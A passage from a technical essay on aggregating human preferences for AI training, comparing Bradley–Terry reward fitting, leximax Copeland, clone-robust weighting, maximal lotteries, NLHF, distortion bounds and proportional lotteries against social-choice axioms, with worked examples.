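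The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because it doesn't return the larger group's ranking even though that ranking is attainable. The published proof gives (1, 1) as weights that produce this ranking, but those weights would put c above c′. The weights (1, 2/δ) do produce it. Nasipuri and colleagues also note that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector and that the theorem holds once it is corrected.

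Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Within that limit, comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features have the most influence on the weights. To rank c′ above c, the second weight would have to be more than 1/δ times the first. That would make the reward gap between b and c much larger than a two-to-one split supports, with almost no gain in fit to offset it.

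### Why majority verdicts are not enough

One possible fix is to penalise the reward only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair. Ge and colleagues show that this restores pairwise majority consistency, but not Pareto efficiency. In fact, no linear rule that depends only on majority verdicts is Pareto efficient.

The proof uses nine responses, each described by four features. For each feature, one response has the value 1 and another has −1, and both have 0 on the other three features. The ninth response, c*, has the value 1/5 on all four. Its linear reward is a fifth of the sum of the feature weights, which is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight responses always has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight, so no linear reward can put c* first.

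Suppose that a majority prefers c* to each of the other responses. The rule still has to rank some other response above c*. For each response it could rank above c*, Ge and colleagues construct a set of five ballots that gives the same majority verdicts but in which all five annotators prefer c* to that response. A rule that depends only on the majority verdicts returns the same ranking for every set, so for at least one set it reverses a unanimous preference.

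This also limits what any repair can achieve. The response c* is a Condorcet winner, but no voting rule can make a linear reward rank it first.

### Leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues therefore propose leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, a rule that uses unanimous preferences as well as majority verdicts.

1. Count how many majority contests each response wins. This is its Copeland score.
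2. List every pair on which all annotators agree, and allow only weights that order all these pairs correctly.
3. Among the responses that some allowed weights would rank first, put the one with the highest Copeland score in first place.
4. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, until every response has a place.
5. Choose any weights that produce the finished ranking.

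Step 2 always leaves some weights to choose from, because each annotator's own weights respect every unanimous preference. Each test in steps 3 and 4 is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. In the example with six responses, the Copeland scores range from 5 for a to 0 for c. The rule returns the larger group's ranking, with c′ above c.

Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies Pareto efficiency, monotonicity for the winner, and pairwise majority consistency whenever the majority ranking is attainable. They also prove that it satisfies majority consistency, which requires that a response ranked first by more than half of the annotators come first. However, the rule fails separability, so two groups whose ballots each produce the same ranking may produce a different one when combined.

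It needs only the majority verdict on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from a sample. This is reasonable for majorities, but unanimity is much harder to estimate. If 14 percent of a population disagree about a pair, 20 randomly chosen annotators have about a one in twenty chance of all agreeing. A single careless label can also remove a pair from the list when the whole population agrees on it.

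The rule also determines only the order of the responses it was given. Many choices of weights produce the same order, but they can rank new responses differently. They can also produce different gaps between rewards, which affect the last training step.

### Principles as voters

Large groups of annotators seldom agree unanimously, so Pareto efficiency protects few of their preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when the voters are principles, like the written ones that guide comparisons between responses in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. They treat each principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter that prefers whichever response follows it better. A Pareto violation then gives the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful, which is hard to defend. Majority axioms are less attractive here, since helpfulness and honesty could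 outvote harmlessness on every pair.

Making the reward model more flexible does not guarantee that it satisfies these axioms. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can fail both, and that neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters can fail Pareto efficiency. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers.

However, their counterexamples need more responses as the model grows. The counterexample for a polynomial of degree d needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, and the one for a network with 1,000 hidden units needs about 1.5 billion. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but these theorems don't show that a large model will fail on a dataset of ordinary size.

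Their positive result assumes different data. Suppose that the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction of the feature space equally often. If at least two voters' weights point in different directions, a linear Bradley–Terry fit is then Pareto efficient, even on pairs that nobody compared. With such data, each voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that voter's weights. If θ reversed a unanimous preference, turning it towards the preferred response would reduce its angle to every voter's weights and lower everyone's loss, so θ could not have been the best fit.

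A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is much harder with hundreds of features, and what counts as even depends on how the features are scaled. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this axiom is desirable here. With two principles, it would require the reward to jump from one to the other when support for the first passed 50 percent of the vote, even though a compromise might be better.

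### Measuring the departure from linearity

Leximax Copeland works only if some weights respect all the unanimous preferences at once. Such weights may not exist, because real annotators may not rank responses by weighted sums of features. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule returns nothing when no such weights exist. In their one-feature example, a single annotator who likes the middle response best is enough to cause this.

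An alternative is to add a separate correction s to each response's reward, so that r = θ · x + s. A linear programme finds the smallest total correction that makes every unanimous and majority preference hold by a fixed margin. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, the method first drops some of them, but never a unanimous preference. The total correction indicates how far the reward has to depart from a weighted sum to satisfy the axioms.

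Each correction applies to one particular response, so it can't be used to score new ones. A second version of the programme therefore also penalises the errors that the weights make on their own. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on data from deliberation experiments in which each member of a five-person group ranked four AI-written statements. They sampled 500 questions, which gave 2,000 statements, and described each statement with 768 features. The table shows the percentage of preferences that each method's weights reversed.

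| | Linear Bradley–Terry | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 2.24 | 0.44 |
| Other majority preferences | 22.71 | 1.72 |
| All | 17.51 | 1.39 |

The overall improvement, reported as 16.12 percent, is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, violations fell by about 92 percent. The first row is more interesting because it shows that Pareto violations occur in real data and that most were avoidable. But the percentages cover the same preferences the methods were fitted to, so they don't measure how well either method would rank new statements.

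*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) keeps ordinary gradient-based training but changes the loss. Under its Soft Kemeny loss, the penalty for a wrongly ordered pair levels off at 1 as the reward gap grows, whereas the Bradley–Terry penalty keeps increasing. With less smoothing, the loss approaches the number of labels that the reward contradicts, which is what the Kemeny rule minimises. In tests on artificial data with five to nine options, Soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner when there was one, while Bradley–Terry often did not.

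They also propose a Soft Copeland loss, but the name may be misleading. Without smoothing, this loss also leads to the Kemeny rule, because it depends only on how many individual labels the reward contradicts. In their theorem about the loss's limit, they count wins using the learned rewards rather than the annotators' preferences.

An and colleagues list both losses as Pareto efficient. Their tests gave every option its own reward, and the Kemeny rule is Pareto efficient in that setting. Ge and colleagues show that the Kemeny rule can lose this property when the reward has to be linear, so a new loss alone doesn't guarantee Pareto efficiency.

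### Does one label per pair rescue ordinary training?

Xiao and colleagues offer their single-label result as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice despite such failures. They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses, though different annotators may label different pairs and the labels may form cycles. Under this assumption, a Bradley–Terry fit finds a Condorcet winner and also satisfies pairwise majority consistency.

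The fit still fails Pareto efficiency under the same assumption. If there are only three labels, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, all three responses get equal rewards, even though every label comparing A and B ranks A higher. Xiao and colleagues consider this failure unimportant, and they are right that no ranking could match all three labels.

Their proof gives each response its own reward, but the result about pairwise majorities also holds for linear rewards. With one label per pair, the ordinary loss is the same as the majority loss of Ge and colleagues, which satisfies the pairwise majority axiom.

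But a single annotator's label may not match the population's majority, and with many pairs, at least one mismatch becomes likely. In the example with six responses, if a different randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, the chance that all fourteen disputed labels match the majority is (2/3)^14, or about 0.3 percent. If one annotator labels all the pairs, the labels form a consistent ranking, but there is a one-in-three chance that it is the minority's.

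The assumption also requires a label for every pair, which is realistic when an annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt but not when annotators compare only some of them. RLHF's success may have a simpler explanation, since Halpern and colleagues observe that it has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

### Near-copies

Near-copies are a problem even when every response has its own reward, because Borda is sensitive to them. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model tends to produce a few kinds of answer to a prompt, each in many wordings. Developers can merge exact duplicates before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

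Copying a response gives it more weight in its rivals' average win rates. Suppose 70 percent of annotators rank a brief answer first, a detailed answer second and a refusal last. The other 30 percent prefer a refusal to an incomplete answer, so they rank the detailed answer first, the refusal second and the brief answer last. The brief answer's win rates against the other two responses add up to 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and the detailed answer's add up to 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. Adding a reworded refusal raises the brief answer's total to 2.1 and the detailed answer's to 2.3, so the detailed answer now wins, even though no annotator ranks a refusal first.

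*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) repairs this by giving each response a weight and counting each comparison in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. A near-copy shares its weight with the response it resembles, so together they count about as much as the original did alone. If the two refusals each get half the usual weight, the scores return to 1.4 and 1.3 and the brief answer wins again.

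Adding a copy at distance ε from an existing response provably changes the other rewards by at most a constant times √ε. This bound loosens quickly as copies become less exact, since a distance of 0.01 already allows a change on the order of 0.1.

The result then depends on how the developer measures the distance between answers. Two medical answers that differ only in recommending 5 or 50 milligrams are almost identical as text, but one could kill the patient. A measure based on wording would push their rewards together. A measure based on meaning would be better, but people may disagree about whether two answers on a contested subject mean the same thing.

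Merging near-copies before training carries a similar risk. In Ge and colleagues' example, c and c′ are near-copies. Merging them would remove the Pareto violation, but it would also delete the only comparison on which all annotators agreed.

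## Would a lottery over answers satisfy better axioms?

A language model usually draws its answer at random from a probability distribution, so it doesn't require the ranking or single winner that Borda, Copeland and ranked pairs produce. A voting rule can return such a distribution directly, which social choice theorists call a lottery. The main candidate for AI training is the maximal lottery, which Kreweras introduced in the 1960s and Fishburn developed in the 1980s.

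To compare two lotteries p and q, draw one response from each. Count the annotators who prefer p's response and subtract those who prefer q's. The average result over many draws is

Σ p(y) q(z) M(y, z),

where M(y, z) is the number of annotators who prefer y to z minus the number who prefer z to y. A maximal lottery has an average margin of at least zero against every other lottery.

This is also the equilibrium of a game. Two players each pick a response without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose response more people prefer wins the margin from the other. As in rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can exploit a fixed choice when the majorities form a cycle, but a suitable random choice can't lose on average. Such a choice always exists, and a linear programme can find it.

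The 23 ballots from the earlier example give a cycle in which A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A therefore gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. The average margin against each response is then zero:

- Against A: (7/11)(−1) + (1/11)(7) = 0
- Against B: (3/11)(1) + (1/11)(−3) = 0
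- Against C: (3/11)(−7) + (7/11)(3) = 0

C wins under Borda but comes up least often here. B has to be common enough to offset C's large win over A.

### Which axioms does it meet?

A Condorcet winner beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote, so the lottery gives it probability 1. The lottery is also Pareto efficient, since it never returns a response that everyone ranks below some other response. If exact copies of a response are added, they share its probability, and the probabilities of the other responses don't change.

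Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, add population consistency, which requires that if two separate groups of voters agree on a winner, merging the groups doesn't change it. No rule that picks winners without chance can satisfy both this axiom and Condorcet consistency. Of the nine voting methods they compared, only the maximal lottery met these two axioms as well as independence of clones.

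The lottery fails monotonicity, a result listed in a table in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Suppose that, in the 23 ballots, one of the two annotators who ranked C, B, A moves A above B. A now beats B by 3 votes, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 3/13, 7/13 and 3/13. A's chance falls from 27 to 23 percent because an annotator ranked it higher.

The lottery satisfies a version of IIA that is weaker than the name suggests. The collective comparison of two lotteries depends only on how people rank the responses in them, but the probability of choosing a response can still depend on other responses. If C is removed from the example, A beats B by one vote and is always chosen. B's probability then falls from 64 percent to zero, even though C had only a 9 percent chance of being chosen.

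### A way around Arrow's theorem

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that only one rule satisfies Pareto efficiency, anonymity and this version of IIA. The lottery this rule ranks highest is the maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* relies on this theorem to recommend maximal lotteries for language models.

Brandl and Brandt's result does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because they change two of its conditions. They allow collective preferences to contain cycles and require only that preferences respond smoothly to small changes in probability and behave sensibly when lotteries are mixed. A most-preferred lottery then always exists.

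They also need each person to prefer one lottery to another exactly when its draw is more likely to be the better of the two. Someone who ranks A over B over C would then prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to getting B for certain, however bad C is. Few patients would have that preference if A were an excellent medical answer, B an adequate one and C a dangerous one.

People might instead weigh each outcome by how much they value it, as standard expected utility theory assumes. An anonymous rule can then meet Arrow's conditions only if each person sorts the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable, in which case the rule is approval voting. The theorem is therefore a good argument for the maximal lottery when the stakes are similar across responses, but a poor one when a single response could do serious harm.

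### Training towards the lottery

No developer can list every possible response and solve the game directly. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) approaches the equilibrium by having the model compete against itself. In the variant that *Jackpot!* tests, training repeats four steps:

1. The current model generates several responses to a prompt.
2. A preference function estimates how often people would prefer each response to each of the others.
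3. Each response receives its average win rate against the others as its reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

The reward resembles a Borda score, except that each response is compared with responses generated by the model. If the model starts to overuse a response A, responses that beat A receive higher rewards. If majority preferences form a cycle, the response the model favours may keep changing, so the method returns an average of the models from all rounds.

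Like RLHF, NLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Halpern and colleagues point out that its target matches the maximal lottery only without this penalty. With two responses, if a share p of annotators prefer A to B, the equilibrium satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · e^((p − 1/2)/τ),

where π₀ is the original model and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 60 percent prefer A, but the original model gave A only 10 percent of the time. With τ = 0.1, the trained model gives A about 23 percent of the time, although A is the Condorcet winner. Even unanimous support raises A's odds only by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so B stays more likely if the original model strongly preferred it. A weaker penalty brings the result closer to the lottery. Standard RLHF has the same limitation.

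### The colour experiments

*Jackpot!* compares the two methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers asked it only one question, what its favourite colour was, and allowed red, green or blue as answers. For each test they generated 2,048 comparisons from an invented population, and they set the penalty to zero for both methods.

In the five-person example from earlier, where three people rank blue first but Borda elects red, RLHF gave red almost every time and the lottery method gave blue. When the researchers removed green, RLHF switched to blue, while the lottery method still gave blue. In a third test, three equal groups formed a majority cycle. The lottery method gave each colour about 33 percent of the time, while RLHF converged on green, which was arbitrary because all three colours tie under Borda.

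These results match the theory, but the setting is tiny. The lottery method looked up win rates in a table of the comparisons, so the experiment didn't test whether a learned preference model generalises to new responses. The cyclic result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two training choices pushed the method towards equal shares, which were the correct answer. The researchers rewarded varied output to keep the method exploring, and they made 10 percent of each training batch a uniform sample of the colours. A cycle with unequal margins, such as the one with probabilities 3/11, 7/11 and 1/11, would be a harder test.

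### How common are cycles, and what do they cost?

The lottery differs from a Condorcet-consistent voting rule only when no response beats all the others, so its value depends partly on how often majorities form cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a result from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a growing pool of annotators, but the number of responses is more likely the cause. If a huge number of annotators rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is only about 9 percent. With hundreds of responses, there are so many groups of three that at least one cycle is almost certain.

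Random rankings also exaggerate disagreement, since real annotators agree about many responses. A cycle among mediocre responses doesn't affect the lottery if one response beats them all.

No single reward function can represent a cycle of preferences. In an example from Dong and colleagues, each response in a three-way cycle wins two thirds of its comparisons with the next. The best-fitting rewards are equal, so they predict a 50 percent win rate for every pair, while a model that predicts each pair separately, as in NLHF, can predict the correct 67 percent.

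A reward model's avoidable error can be split into embedding loss and agreement cost. Embedding loss arises when the model's features don't distinguish two responses. Agreement cost arises when no single reward can match the preferences that the features reveal. In tests on ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, more detailed features lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost.

The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Under the best possible reward, adding detail can't raise the total, because a reward can always ignore extra features. The increase beyond the intermediate level therefore presumably comes from the fitting procedure. The split is still useful to a developer, since better features can't remove the agreement cost.

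### How much welfare can a rule lose?

Comparisons show which response people prefer but not how much they value it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average welfare a training method can lose as a result. In its model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

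In their model, a person prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). The constant η measures how decisively people choose, and setting it to 1 gives the standard Bradley–Terry model. When η is 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99 percent of the time.

The maximal lottery's distortion is

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

The lottery's distortion bound is 1.08 when η is 1 and 2.53 when η is 5, and it approaches η/2 as η grows. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee lower distortion when each person makes one comparison and there are many responses. Borda, and therefore an idealised Bradley–Terry fit, has a distortion of at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the lottery's bound.

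This example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let η be 5. A fifth of the population values response A at 1 and every other response at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and the other responses at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority chooses against it only 62 percent of the time, so A wins about half of its comparisons. All the other pairs are tied too. No method can pick out A from such data, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and every other response has 0.08.

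The proof for the lottery is short. If U denotes average utility, then for any two responses

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ η [U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)], where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

The lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against the best response, so the left side, averaged over the lottery, is at least zero. The best response's utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the lottery's, which equals the formula above.

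Unlike Brandl and Brandt's theorem, this argument is based on how much people value each response, so it doesn't depend on their assumption about chance. It also holds with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, if we compare NLHF with policies that stay at least as close to that model. Under the same restriction, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. The example used to show this requires a response that dominates the comparisons but that the original model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the original model.

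These are worst cases, and the guarantee covers only the population's average. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a subgroup can do much worse. Their method uses what a chatbot knows about its users to serve different lotteries to different groups. In the limit, it gives every group the same guarantee, even when groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, it reduced the average distortion for the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08.

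### Near-ties and near-copies

If 51 percent of annotators prefer A to B, the maximal lottery always returns A. If 2 percent of all annotators switched from A to B, it would always return B. Kim and colleagues object that this gives almost half the population nothing and makes the outcome very sensitive to small errors. The lottery randomizes among responses in a cycle, but not between a majority's preferred response and a minority's.

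The same jump weakens its protection against copies. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can shift the lottery no matter how close it is to the original. Suppose 50.1 percent prefer B to A. Someone rewords A slightly, and 50.1 percent now prefer the new version to both B and the old A. The lottery switches from always returning B to always returning the reworded A, although almost nobody distinguishes the two versions of A. Sampled responses usually differ in such small ways, so independence of exact clones is less useful for chatbots than it first appears.

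Although the penalty breaks Condorcet consistency, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* that a suitable penalty makes the equilibrium change smoothly with the margins. In the 51 percent case, if the original model gave both responses equally often, the model trained with τ = 0.1 gives A 52.5 percent of the time.

### Proportional shares

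A simple alternative is to draw an annotator at random and return that person's favourite, which gives A 51 percent and B 49 percent. But we can't always tell from pairwise comparisons how many people rank each response first. If half the annotators rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair ties and nobody ranks B first. If half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B, every pair still ties, but half the annotators rank B first.

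Kim and colleagues therefore require only approximate proportionality. Under their axiom, each response's probability must be at least a fraction α of the share of annotators who rank it first, where α is positive but may vary with the population. Their rule finds each response's lowest win rate against any rival and makes its probability proportional to that number. The lowest win rate is an upper limit on the share who rank the response first, because those people prefer it to every rival. On the 23 ballots, the three methods give these percentages:

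| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 27 | 64 | 9 |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 28 | 38 | 34 |
| Random annotator's favourite | 35 | 39 | 26 |

The rule is monotonic and Pareto efficient. It also limits manipulation, since a group that makes up a share w of the annotators can't raise its favourite answer's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. That limit is loose, because it would allow a tenth of the annotators to raise their favourite's probability to 55 percent.

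The main drawback is the loss of Condorcet consistency, which would require the lottery to choose the Condorcet winner every time, whereas proportionality reserves some answers for anyone with a different favourite. The proportionality guarantee also weakens as the number of responses grows, because no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population with M responses. With 100 responses, the guarantee is at most 2 percent of a proportional share.

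Kim and colleagues measured the trade-off using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Films chosen by RLHF beat a randomly chosen film in 78 percent of comparisons and those chosen by NLHF in 77 percent, but α was zero for both methods. Films chosen by the proportional rule won only 60 percent, with an α of 0.49. A setting that shifts probability towards responses whose lowest win rate is higher moves the rule gradually between these extremes. When they fine-tuned a language model on general instructions, the differences in win rate and α were much smaller, partly because they had to rely on another AI model to estimate which group each response suited.

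### When may answers vary at random?

Random variation is easiest to accept when every likely answer is decent and people ask often. If annotators disagree about how a story should open, a mixture gives users more variety than one winning style. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about sampling from several policies, which they think is particularly useful in creative work.

A lottery is harder to defend when a person asks once and much depends on the answer. Brandl and Brandt illustrate their theorem with delegates who divide a tax budget, so that a probability of one sixth becomes one sixth of the money. A patient who asks about a drug dose gets a single draw, and a good balance of answers across all patients is no comfort to them. Two patients with the same question could also reasonably object to getting different advice.

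Proportionality is even riskier when some annotators want harmful answers. A user can keep asking until a harmful one appears, and an answer with a 1 percent chance per attempt has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. A developer would have to exclude such answers before applying any lottery. For the remaining contested questions, the model could describe the competing views in one reply, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest when they propose electing several responses at once. The reply would be longer, but what a user learns would not depend on the lottery.
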